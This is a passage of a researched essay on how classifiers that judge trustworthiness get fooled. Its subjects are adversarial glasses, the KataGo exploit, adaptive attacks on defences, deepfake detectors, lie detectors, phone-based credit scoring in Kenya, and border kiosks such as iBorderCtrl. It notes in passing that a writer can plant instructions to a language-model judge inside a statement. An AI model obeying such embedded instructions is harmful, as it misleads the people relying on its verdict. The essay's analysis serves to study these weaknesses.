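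All these attacks change a digital file directly, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, solved this by restricting the change to glasses frames. A program searched for a colour pattern that would still work after printing and when the wearer's head moved slightly, and the researchers printed it on glossy paper and fixed it to real frames. Wearers trying only to avoid recognition succeeded in at least 80 per cent of the video images. A man trying to pass for the actress Milla Jovovich succeeded in about 88 per cent.

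Impersonation was less reliable than avoidance, and two of the six attempts worked in only about 16 per cent of the images. The researchers also had full knowledge of the networks, which they themselves had trained to recognise at most 143 people. The experiment therefore shows that a wearer with no particular skill can carry out an attack that only a computer could have designed, but not that a stranger could get past a commercial identity check in paper glasses.

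*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained by playing against KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games, even with KataGo at full strength, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded. KataGo kept playing elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring.

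Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied these games and learned to exploit the weakness a machine had found. He then beat KataGo in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. Similarly, a job applicant might be able to deceive an interview-scoring system without understanding it, if somebody with a computer had found a weakness and could explain it to them.

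Pelrine had some advantages that most deceivers lack. He already played Go very well, could see the board, and found out at the end of every game whether the method had worked. The weakness was also simple enough to describe in a sentence, unlike a pattern of changes to thousands of pixels, which no one could memorise.

The weakness was hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. Every defence had been somewhat successful against the attacks it was built for. But the new attackers won 91 per cent of games against a KataGo that had practised on positions of this kind, 81 per cent against one that had been through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 per cent against one with a different type of network. Most of these attackers used variations on the same ring.

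### Why defences looked better than they were

The oldest serious defence is adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but they measured this with the kind of attack the network had trained on. Many later defences had a similar problem, because their inventors concluded that the classifier was safe after showing that existing attacks failed.

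An attacker who knows about a defence will design an attack to suit it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Many standard attacks follow the slope of the classifier's score, meaning the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. A defence can make this slope hard to calculate, for example by adding randomness, without removing the errors that the slope would lead to. Standard attacks then fail and the defence seems to work, but an adaptive attack can still find the errors. Lowd and Meek had also noticed that when a spam filter gives deliberately inconsistent answers, a spammer only has to send more test messages and average the results.

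In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and got round all of them. The defences' inventors had also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, but hadn't tried hard enough. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But it is a reason to be wary when a vendor reports that its own tests failed to fool its product.

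Adversarial training has held up better under this kind of scrutiny than most defences, but it has not come close to solving the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached a then-record 74 per cent accuracy under attack on a standard collection of small photographs. Undefended networks correctly classify nearly all of these photographs when they are unaltered.

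### Where image and text classifiers stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has found that adversarially trained networks can share weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that when an attacker uses an adversarially trained network as the substitute, the resulting attacks transfer well, including to other adversarially trained networks. It explains that the training pushes different networks to rely on the same meaningful parts of the image, so disturbing those parts affects all of them. An earlier study cited in *RobustBlack* (2024) had found that attacks don't transfer to adversarially trained networks, but those attacks were computed on ordinary networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how far pairs of networks are sensitive to changes in the same places. Undefended networks had almost no overlap, while adversarially trained ones consistently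 overlapped, and a simple attack transferred among them about as well as the best specialised one. If many banks bought classifiers defended in this way, an attacker who found a weakness in one might be able to exploit it in several.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) is the recent study closest to trust-assessment. Deepfake detectors are meant to distinguish real faces from synthetic or manipulated ones, so an identity check may depend on one. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors, altered 2,000 fake images slightly so that each detector in turn would accept them as real, and tested the altered images on all the others. The attack success rate, meaning the share of fakes that a detector would have caught but now accepts, averaged 7.21 per cent for one method of attack and 19.52 per cent for another, which searched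 for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

The success rate rose above these averages, to 64.48 per cent, when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if *any* altered version of it fooled the detector. They left out versions made on detectors that had the same basic network as the target or had seen all of its fake training images, which by the study's design still left 60 or 80 versions of each image. The higher figure therefore applies to an attacker who can make dozens of attempts or knows which version to send. The averages are closer to the chances of an attacker with one attempt and no such knowledge. The results fit both Katzir and Elovici's warning and the more alarming view, because a single attack on an unknown detector usually fails but the detectors are still weak. The safety of an identity check may depend a good deal on how often it lets the same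 person try again.

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, cite a 2021 experiment on a text classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 94.9 per cent accuracy. A program queried the classifier to find out which words mattered, then replaced some words with rarer synonyms, such as "tremendous" for "wonderful". Accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent, which is worse than chance. Language models can now rewrite a whole statement on request, and when Kleinberg and colleagues aimed such rewriting at the lie detector in use, the detector's accuracy fell to chance level.

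### Does a liar resemble an altered photograph?

In the linear example, the attacker moved all 1,000 features in the right direction at once, each by 0.1. Someone in an interview might manage to control ten of them, and would have to change each by 10 to get the same effect. People also can't change one feature of their behaviour at a time, because the features are connected. A candidate who speaks more slowly to sound calm may pause more, and the pauses may lower the score. Nobody can carry out the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues with their voice and face, but the printed glasses and the ring of stones show that a person can sometimes carry out simpler versions.

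In another respect, a liar has more freedom than someone altering a photograph. Researchers limit the size of the change because the altered image has to look like the original. A lie has no honest original for the police to compare it with, so the liar can change as much as they like, provided that the story still supports the claim and doesn't arouse suspicion. Experiments on text are usually stricter and require the new version to keep the meaning of the old one. Pfründer and colleagues discarded 70 of 293 statements rewritten by people because they had drifted too far from the original story. Some of those might still have worked for a real liar. Success rates in such experiments could therefore understate what a liar can do with the text, though they may overstate it in other ways, for instance because participants get more attempts than a real claimant would.

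Another difference is that nobody disputes what a photograph of a panda shows, so researchers can count how often an attack works and retrain the classifier on altered photographs labeled as pandas. Hotmail's users could similarly tell Hotmail which messages were spam. With a robbery report, the police may never find out whether the robbery happened, so they can't count the lies that got through or label them for retraining. This uncertainty also hampers research, because most studies of lie detectors have to use statements that volunteers wrote for the purpose. Liars, too, may learn only whether their claim succeeded, not whether the wording affected the outcome.

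The comparison holds best for written statements, because the writer controls every word, can revise at leisure, and can test drafts on a substitute classifier if one is available. Pfründer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people and programs attacked a sentiment classifier by replacing words. Once the researchers required the new text to keep its meaning and be grammatical, people succeeded about as often as the programs and did so more efficiently. But people know much more about which words express pleasure or disappointment than about which words make a statement look true. When the judge is a general-purpose language model, the writer can also try to influence the result by including instructions to the model in the text.

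The comparison is much weaker for records that take time or money to change. A borrower can't add 0.1 to each of 1,000 entries in a bank history, because many of the entries come from an employer, a landlord or the bank itself. Even the entries the borrower controls, such as when the phone bill is paid, may take time or money to change. The borrower then mostly has to decide, as the economists described, whether a higher score is worth what it takes to get it. A hidden weakness in the classifier helps only if the borrower has the means to exploit it.

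## The view that judges can be built to withstand gaming

In the economists' model, people stop changing a cue once the next change would take more effort than the gain is worth, so a designer who knows how hard each cue is to change can allow for gaming in advance. People also often misunderstand what a rule rewards, which limits gaming further. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a way of choosing rules that accounts for how hard cues are to change. They tested it in Kenya on people who could earn money by gaming the rules, and knew of no earlier attempt to do this in practice.

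### How far a person moves

Suppose a judge gives a cue a weight of $b$, so that each extra unit of it is worth $b$ to the person being judged. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing the cue by $d$ costs the person $\frac{1}{2}cd^2$, so small changes cost almost nothing and each further unit costs more than the last. After a change of $d$, the next unit costs about $cd$, so the person stops when $cd = b$, having changed the cue by $b/c$. This change doubles if $b$ doubles and halves if $c$ doubles.

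With several cues, the costs form a table of numbers, the matrix $C$. Its diagonal holds the cost of changing each cue, and the other entries record whether changing one cue makes another easier or harder to change. Someone whose natural behaviour is $x_0$ picks the behaviour $x$ that makes

$$b^{\top}x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^{\top}C(x-x_0)$$

as large as possible, which is

$$x = x_0 + C^{-1}b$$

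People therefore change their cues in whatever direction raises their score, and they most change the ones that are easiest to change. The model has no threshold, so every point is worth something, as when a score sets the size of a loan.

If $C$ is the same for everyone, gaming raises everyone's score by the same amount, $b^{\top}C^{-1}b$. The judge can subtract this amount to recover the scores people would have had without gaming. The gaming may still waste a lot of effort. In the 2020 version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues point out that a designer who cares about this waste can add it to the errors the rule is meant to minimise.

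Gaming makes the judge's predictions worse only when some people are better at it than others, because a high score can then reflect either trustworthiness or skill at raising scores. Björkegren and colleagues take this point from Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), which showed that such differences reduce the information available in a market. In Spence's model of schooling, how hard the cue was to acquire depended only on the quality that employers cared about, so the cue could separate people perfectly. Here, the ability to game also varies for unrelated reasons, such as free time or skill with a phone. Gaming can even improve the predictions if the people who find it easy are mostly the ones the judge is meant to identify.

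### One cheap cue and one costly cue

Suppose the right credit limit for each applicant is the sum of two independent cues, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One cue is easy to game, with a difficulty $c$ of 1, and the other is harder, with a difficulty of 10. Half the applicants never game. The other half find gaming twice as easy as these values suggest, so they change each cue by $2b/c$. The lender doesn't know which applicants game.

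Without gaming, giving each cue a weight of 1 would predict everyone's limit perfectly. The gamers respond to these weights by adding 2 to the cue that is easier to game and 0.2 to the harder one, which raises their scores by 2.2. The lender can subtract the average rise of 1.1, but the gamers' scores are then still 1.1 too high and everyone else's are 1.1 too low.

Dropping the cheap cue would stop most of the gaming, but the lender would lose half of what it knew about applicants. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the weights $b$ and the constant $a$ that minimise the average squared error *after* people have moved:

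$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - a - b^{\top}(x_0 + C^{-1}b)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the right decision for each person. Ordinary regression uses the same formula without the term $C^{-1}b$. In the example, the task comes down to minimising

$$(1-b_1)^2 + (1-b_2)^2 + \left(b_1^2 + \frac{b_2^2}{10}\right)^2$$

where $b_1$ is the weight on the cheap cue and $b_2$ the weight on the costly one. The first two terms are the error from giving the cues less weight than they naturally deserve, and the last is the error from gaming that remains after the lender has subtracted the average rise. The best weights are about 0.56 and 0.93. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

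| Rule | Weight on cheap cue | Weight on costly cue | Points gained by gamers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Natural weights | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Cheap cue dropped | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Robust weights | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The robust weights look worse on old records. If nobody had gamed, they would have a typical error of 0.45 even with the best possible constant, while the natural weights would make no errors. A lender who compared the two rules on past applicants would therefore pick the wrong one.

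Many companies deal with gaming by retraining the rule on recent data. In the example, repeated retraining would move the weight on the easily faked cue from 1 to 0.45, then to 0.80, 0.57 and 0.72, before eventually settling at about 0.66. The typical error would then be 0.63, slightly worse than with the robust weights, because each retraining treats the latest behaviour as fixed and ignores that a smaller weight would reduce gaming. *Improving Information*, by Frankel and Kartik, describes the better policy as flattening: a designer who can commit to a rule should give the data less weight than seems justified.

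Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable rule. In one simulation, which Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how much damage gaming can do, the retrained rule was still switching between two bad sets of weights after a thousand rounds. Its average squared error stayed above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

### The Kenyan experiment

The method was meant for lenders that set credit limits based on how people use their phones. During the study, in 2019 and early 2020, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so they instead paid participants for being classified in a particular way.

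Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number and timing of calls, but not what anyone said or wrote. Participants also took a survey and a reasoning test, which measured the traits that the rules would later be used to predict, such as income and intelligence. In some weeks, participants were paid only for sharing their data, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks, they also received a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

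The researchers used these rewards to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. By their estimates, a reward of one US cent per text led the average participant to send about 29 more texts a week. The same reward per call led to only about two more outgoing calls or one more incoming call. Texts received were nearly as easy to increase as texts sent, perhaps because people tend to reply. Irregular patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple totals. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changing their behaviour twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The estimates for single behaviours are rough. Before any modelling, the measured effect of a one-cent reward per text was 24.5 more texts sent, with a standard error of 16. But the tests leave little doubt that people changed the behaviours they were paid to change.

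In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for being classified as, for example, a high earner. Some faced a standard rule, which did not account for gaming, and others a robust rule, which did. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that it would fit on a small screen. The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The robust rule lowered the amount for calls slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were slightly harder to change.

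The researchers told some participants only what the reward was for. They showed others the exact formula, with sliders for calculating how much different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical difference between what the rule paid participants and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics tested.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
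| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing the formula made the standard rule's error 23 per cent larger. A judge who switched to the robust rule and published it would have an error only 9.3 per cent larger than with the hidden standard rule (about 8 per cent in the 2020 version). The robust rule did about 11 per cent worse when shown than when hidden. With the formula shown, the robust rule's advantage over the standard one is statistically significant when all the characteristics are pooled ($p = 0.021$), but for income alone the advantage could easily be due to chance.

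Three things limit what a lender can conclude from this. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income and intelligence, so even the better rule predicted both poorly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also report, in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them, so the robust rule's advantage may be larger than usual. And people paid to look like high earners may behave differently from people who need a loan.

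Still, the experiment tested the theory in a way that simulations can't. Using only the costs measured earlier, the model predicted that publishing the robust rule would increase the error by 9.8 per cent, very close to what happened. It was much less accurate for the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Participants who could see an easily gamed formula exploited it far less than the model predicted.

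### When people misread the rule

One reason may be that people are bad at working out how to respond. When participants knew the reward but not the formula, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the formula rewarded. People trying to pass for high earners sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, although the formula rewarded calls and penalised texts. These changes could be due to chance, but across all the formulas, 21 per cent of the changes were statistically significant and in the wrong direction.

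Once participants could see the formula, 75 per cent of the changes went in the right direction. But only 17 per cent were both in the right direction and statistically significant, so even with a formula and a calculator, people didn't respond as consistently as the model assumes.

In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that people tended to underestimate how much the most important cue mattered and overestimate how much the least important one did. These errors grew when there were more cues or when the cues' weights were more unequal. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into the cue they had started out weakest on.

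Ebrahimi and colleagues show that applicants' mistakes about how a judge weighs cues can hurt the judge as well as help it. Suppose a score is 0.7 times the first cue plus 0.3 times the second, and the threshold is 6. Applicants think the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and each tries to reach the threshold with as little effort as possible, where the effort of changing a cue rises with the square of the change. An applicant with 3 on the first cue and 8 on the second has a true score of 4.5 but thinks it is 5.0. They do too little and fail with about 5.5. An applicant who starts with 6 and 3 has a true score of 5.1 but thinks it is 4.8. They do more than they need to and pass with about 6.3.

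If the first applicant deserves approval and the second doesn't, their mistakes make the judge's decisions worse. If both had read the weights correctly and been willing to do what it took, both would have passed. So whether misreading helps or hurts the judge depends on who makes which mistake, and a designer can't know that without studying the applicants.

Misreading also affects how strict a judge should be. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The best threshold in this model is lower than in the usual one, which assumes that people game the rule perfectly. They also prove that, among a broad class of models in which nobody goes to more trouble than approval is worth, assuming perfect gamers leads to the threshold that places the greatest burden on deserving applicants. In Lv and colleagues' model,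 which is based on prospect theory (a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks), a judge can likewise be too strict by guarding against gaming that never happens.

A designer can exploit people's mistakes by choosing a more lenient rule, but this is risky if the mistakes don't last. Participants in Kenya began responding in the right direction as soon as someone showed them the formula. An applicant who works out a lender's formula can show it to others.

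### Deciding partly by lot

A judge can also make gaming not worth the effort by approving people with a probability that rises gradually with their score. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Braverman and Garg of the benefits of randomised rules. The earlier example with 1,000 applicants shows how these benefits can arise. True scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the 400 people with 6 or more deserved approval, approval was worth 1, and each extra point took effort equivalent to 0.5.

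Suppose the judge rejects everyone who scores below 5 and approves everyone above 7. For scores in between, the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 to 1. One extra point raises an applicant's chance by at most 0.5, which is worth no more than the effort of gaining the point, so gaming never leaves anyone better off. If the chance rose slightly more slowly, gaming would leave applicants worse off. On average, the judge makes 50 mistakes, approving 25 undeserving people between 5 and 6 and rejecting 25 deserving people between 6 and 7.

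The fixed threshold of 8 makes no mistakes if everyone games, but 100 if only half do. The lottery makes about 50 in either case, so it is more useful when the judge doesn't know how many people will game. It also spares deserving applicants from having to game, and it helps when gaming is harder for some groups. In the earlier example with two groups, a threshold of 7.5 produced 50 mistakes, all favouring the group that could game more easily. The lottery produces the same number, split evenly between the groups.

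The slope has to match the lowest cost at which applicants can game. If the cost of a point fell to 0.25, everyone with a true score of 3 or more would find it worthwhile to move up to 7, and 300 undeserving people would pass. The judge could prevent this by spreading the lottery over scores from 4 to 8, but would then make about 100 mistakes. Applicants must also be unable to reapply for a new draw. Someone with a 25 per cent chance of approval who can apply ten times has a 94 per cent chance of passing at least once.

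Randomising the weights themselves is less reliable. Suppose a rule pays either nothing or 10 shillings per call, depending on a coin toss after the calls are made. Someone who cares only about their average earnings will make as many calls as they would if the rule always paid 5 shillings per call. Björkegren and colleagues note that this uncertainty reduces gaming only if people dislike risk. They also object that it undermines a main purpose of publishing a rule, which is to let people know how they are evaluated. A lottery with published odds meets this objection, but two applicants with the same score can still get different answers, which many of them would probably consider unfair.

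### The trouble with relying on costs

The robust method requires measuring how hard each cue is to change. In Kenya, recruiting participants and measuring their natural behaviour and how hard it was to change took 19 weeks. Asking people to guess is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues had 171 people, including researchers and online workers, predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The correlation between their guesses and the measured difficulty was only 0.30. They recognised that calls were harder to change than texts, but their answers implied that calls were about 1.4 times as hard to change, when in the experiment they were nearly 14 times as hard.

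Even these guesses could help. In a simulation based on the measured costs, an income rule designed from the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement of a rule designed from the measurements. An intelligence rule designed from the guesses did no better than the standard rule. In another simulation, from the 2020 version, the designer assumed gaming was twice as costly as it was and ignored how changing one cue affects the others. These mistakes raised the robust rule's average squared error from about 2 to 11, but the standard rule's was nearly 4,000. Rough cost estimates can evidently be much better than none when gaming would otherwise be severe.

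The method is harder to apply to a lie detector. A researcher could pay people a small sum to add detail to invented stories and measure how much they added, but these volunteers would have less to gain than someone making a false claim in a real case. The method also needs a set of cases in which the right answer is known, which lenders have but the police often don't.

A cue can also become easier to change after the designer has measured how hard it is to change. In the two-cue example, suppose a new app makes the harder cue as easy to change as the other. If the lender keeps the robust rule unchanged, its typical error rises from 0.60 to 1.47, slightly worse than giving everyone the same limit. The rule fails because it puts so much weight on a cue that used to be hard to change. Language models may already have made some cues, such as a detailed and well-written account, easier to produce.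 Björkegren and colleagues suggest working out some costs from market prices, so that a designer can adjust the weights when, for example, calls become cheaper. Most cues in speech or writing have no market price, so the designer would have to notice the change and measure again.

The participants in Kenya also had much less to gain than a serious fraudster. They typically earned three or four dollars a week and had only days to respond to each challenge. The researchers gave them some help by using focus groups to find effective ways of changing different behaviours and discussing such methods with participants when they joined. But nobody was likely to buy equipment or spend months studying the rule for a reward of at most ten dollars.

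Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a man who studied a phone-based lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The assumption that each further change takes more effort or money than the last fits a person sending texts by hand much better than it fits someone with many SIM cards, who spends most of that effort and money before the first loan. A lender that tuned its rule to ordinary borrowers might make more accurate predictions about most of them and still lose $30,000 to someone like him.

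## The view that these systems measure too little to be worth deceiving

In the Kenyan experiment, phone use was a poor guide to income even when nobody was gaming the rule. Some critics think many systems that assess trustworthiness, particularly lie detectors, measure their target as poorly or worse. If a system sorts honest and dishonest people no better than a coin toss, a liar who passes does so by chance, not by deceiving it. In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) urge people to ask what purpose such systems serve instead of assuming that they do what their makers claim. They argue that the purpose is political, because the systems help states to manage people at borders.

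### What a judge has to go on

In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *SVC 2025* (2025), which describes a competition for builders of lie detectors, still gives 54 per cent as the human baseline.

Even the 54 per cent depends on how the experiments were set up. People tend to believe what they hear, and the experiments usually contain as many lies as truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-analyses Bond and DePaulo's data, taking both facts into account. A judge who believes 61 of every 100 truths and 53 of every 100 lies is right 54 per cent of the time if half the statements are lies. If only one in ten is a lie, the same judge is right about 60 per cent of the time,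 despite being no better at telling lies from truths.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, or because there are few signs to see. Pfründer and colleagues cite earlier research that favours the second explanation. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, DePaulo and others reviewed 158 possible cues to lying in 2003 and concluded that most were unreliable. In much of this research, students lied because an experimenter told them to, so some cues could be stronger when the liar has more to lose.

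Written statements give these systems a little more to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who judged directly whether a statement was deceptive were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. When people rated only how detailed the statement was, and the researchers used that rating to sort truths from lies, accuracy rose to 65 to 70 per cent.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, give a formula for how far a cue can take a judge. Let $g$ be the gap between the average truth and the average lie on some cue, in units of the usual spread among statements of the same kind. With equal numbers of truths and lies,

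$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(g/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Single cues that software extracts by counting words have a $g$ of about 0.26, which gives 55.2 per cent. The presence of details that someone could check has a $g$ of 0.49, which gives 59.7 per cent.

Weak cues can add up. If $n$ independent cues each have a gap of $g$, together they work like one cue with a gap of $g\sqrt{n}$. Reaching 74 per cent accuracy takes a gap of about 1.3, or roughly 25 independent cues with gaps of 0.26. Real cues overlap, since someone who names more places will probably also give more times. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that judges who combined the known cues well could reach about 68 per cent. A classifier that does much better than this may be using cues that psychologists missed, or it may be detecting something other than lying.

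### Learning the staging

Researchers need reliably labeled truths and lies to train a classifier, and the easiest way to get lies is to ask people to lie. These lies may then differ from the truths in ways unrelated to lying. In the collections that text researchers reuse most often, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so a classifier can separate them by learning how Mechanical Turk workers write. About a quarter of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used these collections, and they warn that the accuracy figures may be too high as a result.

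The stories that both Kleinberg and colleagues and Pfründer and colleagues used have a milder version of this problem. One group of people wrote about something that had happened to them in the past six months. Another group read a two- or three-sentence summary of such an event and imagined the rest. Nobody in the second group was trying to get away with a lie. A classifier trained on these stories may learn to recognise imagined events, which would help against some liars, but much less against someone who reports a false robbery by describing a real one from a few years ago. Loconte and colleagues point out that people build lies from their own experiences and mix false details into true accounts.

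If a classifier has learned the staging, its accuracy should fall when the staging changes. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a classifier that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions, and others in which cues that worked across topics in one language failed in another. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector that uses sound and video. It was 87.8 per cent accurate on recordings from real trials. But when its developers trained it on two other collections of recordings and tested it on a third, its accuracy averaged 60.1 per cent across the three possible combinations. Without two components the developers had added, the average was 51.9 per cent.

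Using real trials avoids the problem of participants lying on instruction, but researchers often have to infer who lied from what the court decided. A classifier trained on such labels could learn which witnesses courts disbelieve, and it would repeat any mistakes the courts made.

### Two border systems

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) is a kiosk with an animated face that interviews travellers. Its sensors can record voice, posture and facial movement. Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, argues in San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) that people, including experts, are terrible at spotting lies and seldom find out when they are wrong. If so, a machine could do better than people without being very accurate.

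AVATAR's developers could establish little in its first trials outside a laboratory. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, their account by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes 258 interviews in Nogales, Arizona, with people applying for faster border crossings. For lack of time, the system used only the voice. It compared each answer with the person's normal way of speaking and flagged large departures, so that someone who was nervous throughout wouldn't look suspicious. But an honest applicant might also sound different when asked about using another name "for illegal purposes".

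The Nogales trials tested whether the kiosk could hold an interview, and the team left the accuracy of its flags to later studies. The applicants had already passed background checks, and officers seldom rejected anyone at the interview, so the trials probably included too few liars to measure accuracy. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* says that the developers claimed a success rate of 60 to 75 per cent, and that the Canadian and EU border agencies also tried the system.

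Other voice analysers give little reason for optimism. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite an experiment in which one caught only 15 per cent of liars, though judging how bad it was would also require knowing what share of honest people it flagged. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried another for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded that it wasn't useful.

iBorderCtrl, a project that received €4.5 million from the EU, went further than AVATAR in claiming to measure "biomarkers of deceit". Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions on their own computer before the journey, and software would look for brief facial movements that supposedly accompany lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik examined the project's published documents. The software reduced each second of video to 38 numbers, which recorded things like blinks, reddening of the face and the direction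 of head movements. One of the 38 was the person's gender.

The developers trained and tested the software on 32 people playing roles. The "deceptive" ones received a false identity and a short life story, and packed a suitcase containing soap powder as a stand-in for drugs. Each person answered 13 questions, and the developers cut the video into 86,586 examples. They reported that, for people whose video they hadn't used in training, the software correctly classified 73.66 per cent of the deceptive cases and 75.55 per cent of the truthful ones.

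The 86,586 examples came from only 32 people, about 2,700 each, and one person's blinks are a poor guide to anyone else's. Even if each person counted as a separate test, an accuracy of 75 per cent would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also object that such a small group can't represent the travelling public, and that a flexible classifier can fit the peculiarities of a few people (overfitting). For instance, only 10 of the 32 were women, so if most of them happened to be playing liars, the software could have treated being a woman as a sign of lying.

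They add that most of the software's flags would be false alarms, as in the National Research Council's example of screening employees for spies. If one traveller in a thousand lied, then by the developers' own figures the software would flag about 330 honest travellers for every liar it caught.

A journalist tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). The journalist answered all 16 questions honestly, and the software classed four answers as false, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Europe's Latest Border Security Efforts Combines Junk Science With Lie Detectors*. Critics have made much of this, but if the developers' error rate applies to single answers, an honest person should expect about four false alarms in 16, and the result is embarrassing mainly for that reason.

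The pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia might have produced better evidence. According to Airport Technology, Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, accused the European Commission of withholding the findings on accuracy and bias, and the Commission stressed in response that iBorderCtrl was a research project. Biometric Update reports that a court later allowed many details of the software to stay secret for commercial reasons. The public case for iBorderCtrl therefore still depends largely on a test in which 32 people played roles.

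### Character from a face

Few scientists would now defend the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso's claim that criminals had recognisable faces and bodies. But people still form impressions of character from faces within moments, and largely agree with one another about them. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) cites research showing that these impressions have little or no basis in fact, then tests whether language models that accept images produce the same ones.

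One study used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered step by step to look more or less trustworthy, or more or less competent, to people. In the trustworthiness experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between two versions of the same face 600 times, and it picked the version that people would expect 73 per cent of the time. The figure was 97 per cent when the faces differed most and 53 per cent, which could be chance, when they differed least. GPT-4o also picked the less trustworthy-looking face as the likelier serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster in 69 per cent of 540 trials. When shown photographs of rhesus monkeys, it rated the ones that people consider nice as more trustworthy 66 per cent of the time.

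Lehr and colleagues repeated two of the experiments on newer models, using the faces that varied in apparent competence. In the second experiment, they asked the models whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in, and who should manage a retirement fund.

| Model | Chose the expected face as more competent | Recommended the expected face |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
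| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

None of these choices can be right, because the faces don't belong to real people. Lehr and colleagues roughly estimate that people doing the first task would choose the expected face only 63 per cent of the time, so the models may apply a rule with no merit more consistently than people do. The newer models would look better on a test that checked only whether a system gives similar answers to similar cases.

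The experiments probably overstate how much a face would matter in practice. The models had to choose between two people from their faces alone, while a recruiter would also supply an application. Lehr and colleagues had first dropped the questions about crime that GPT-4o refused to answer. They also didn't test the newer models on trustworthiness.

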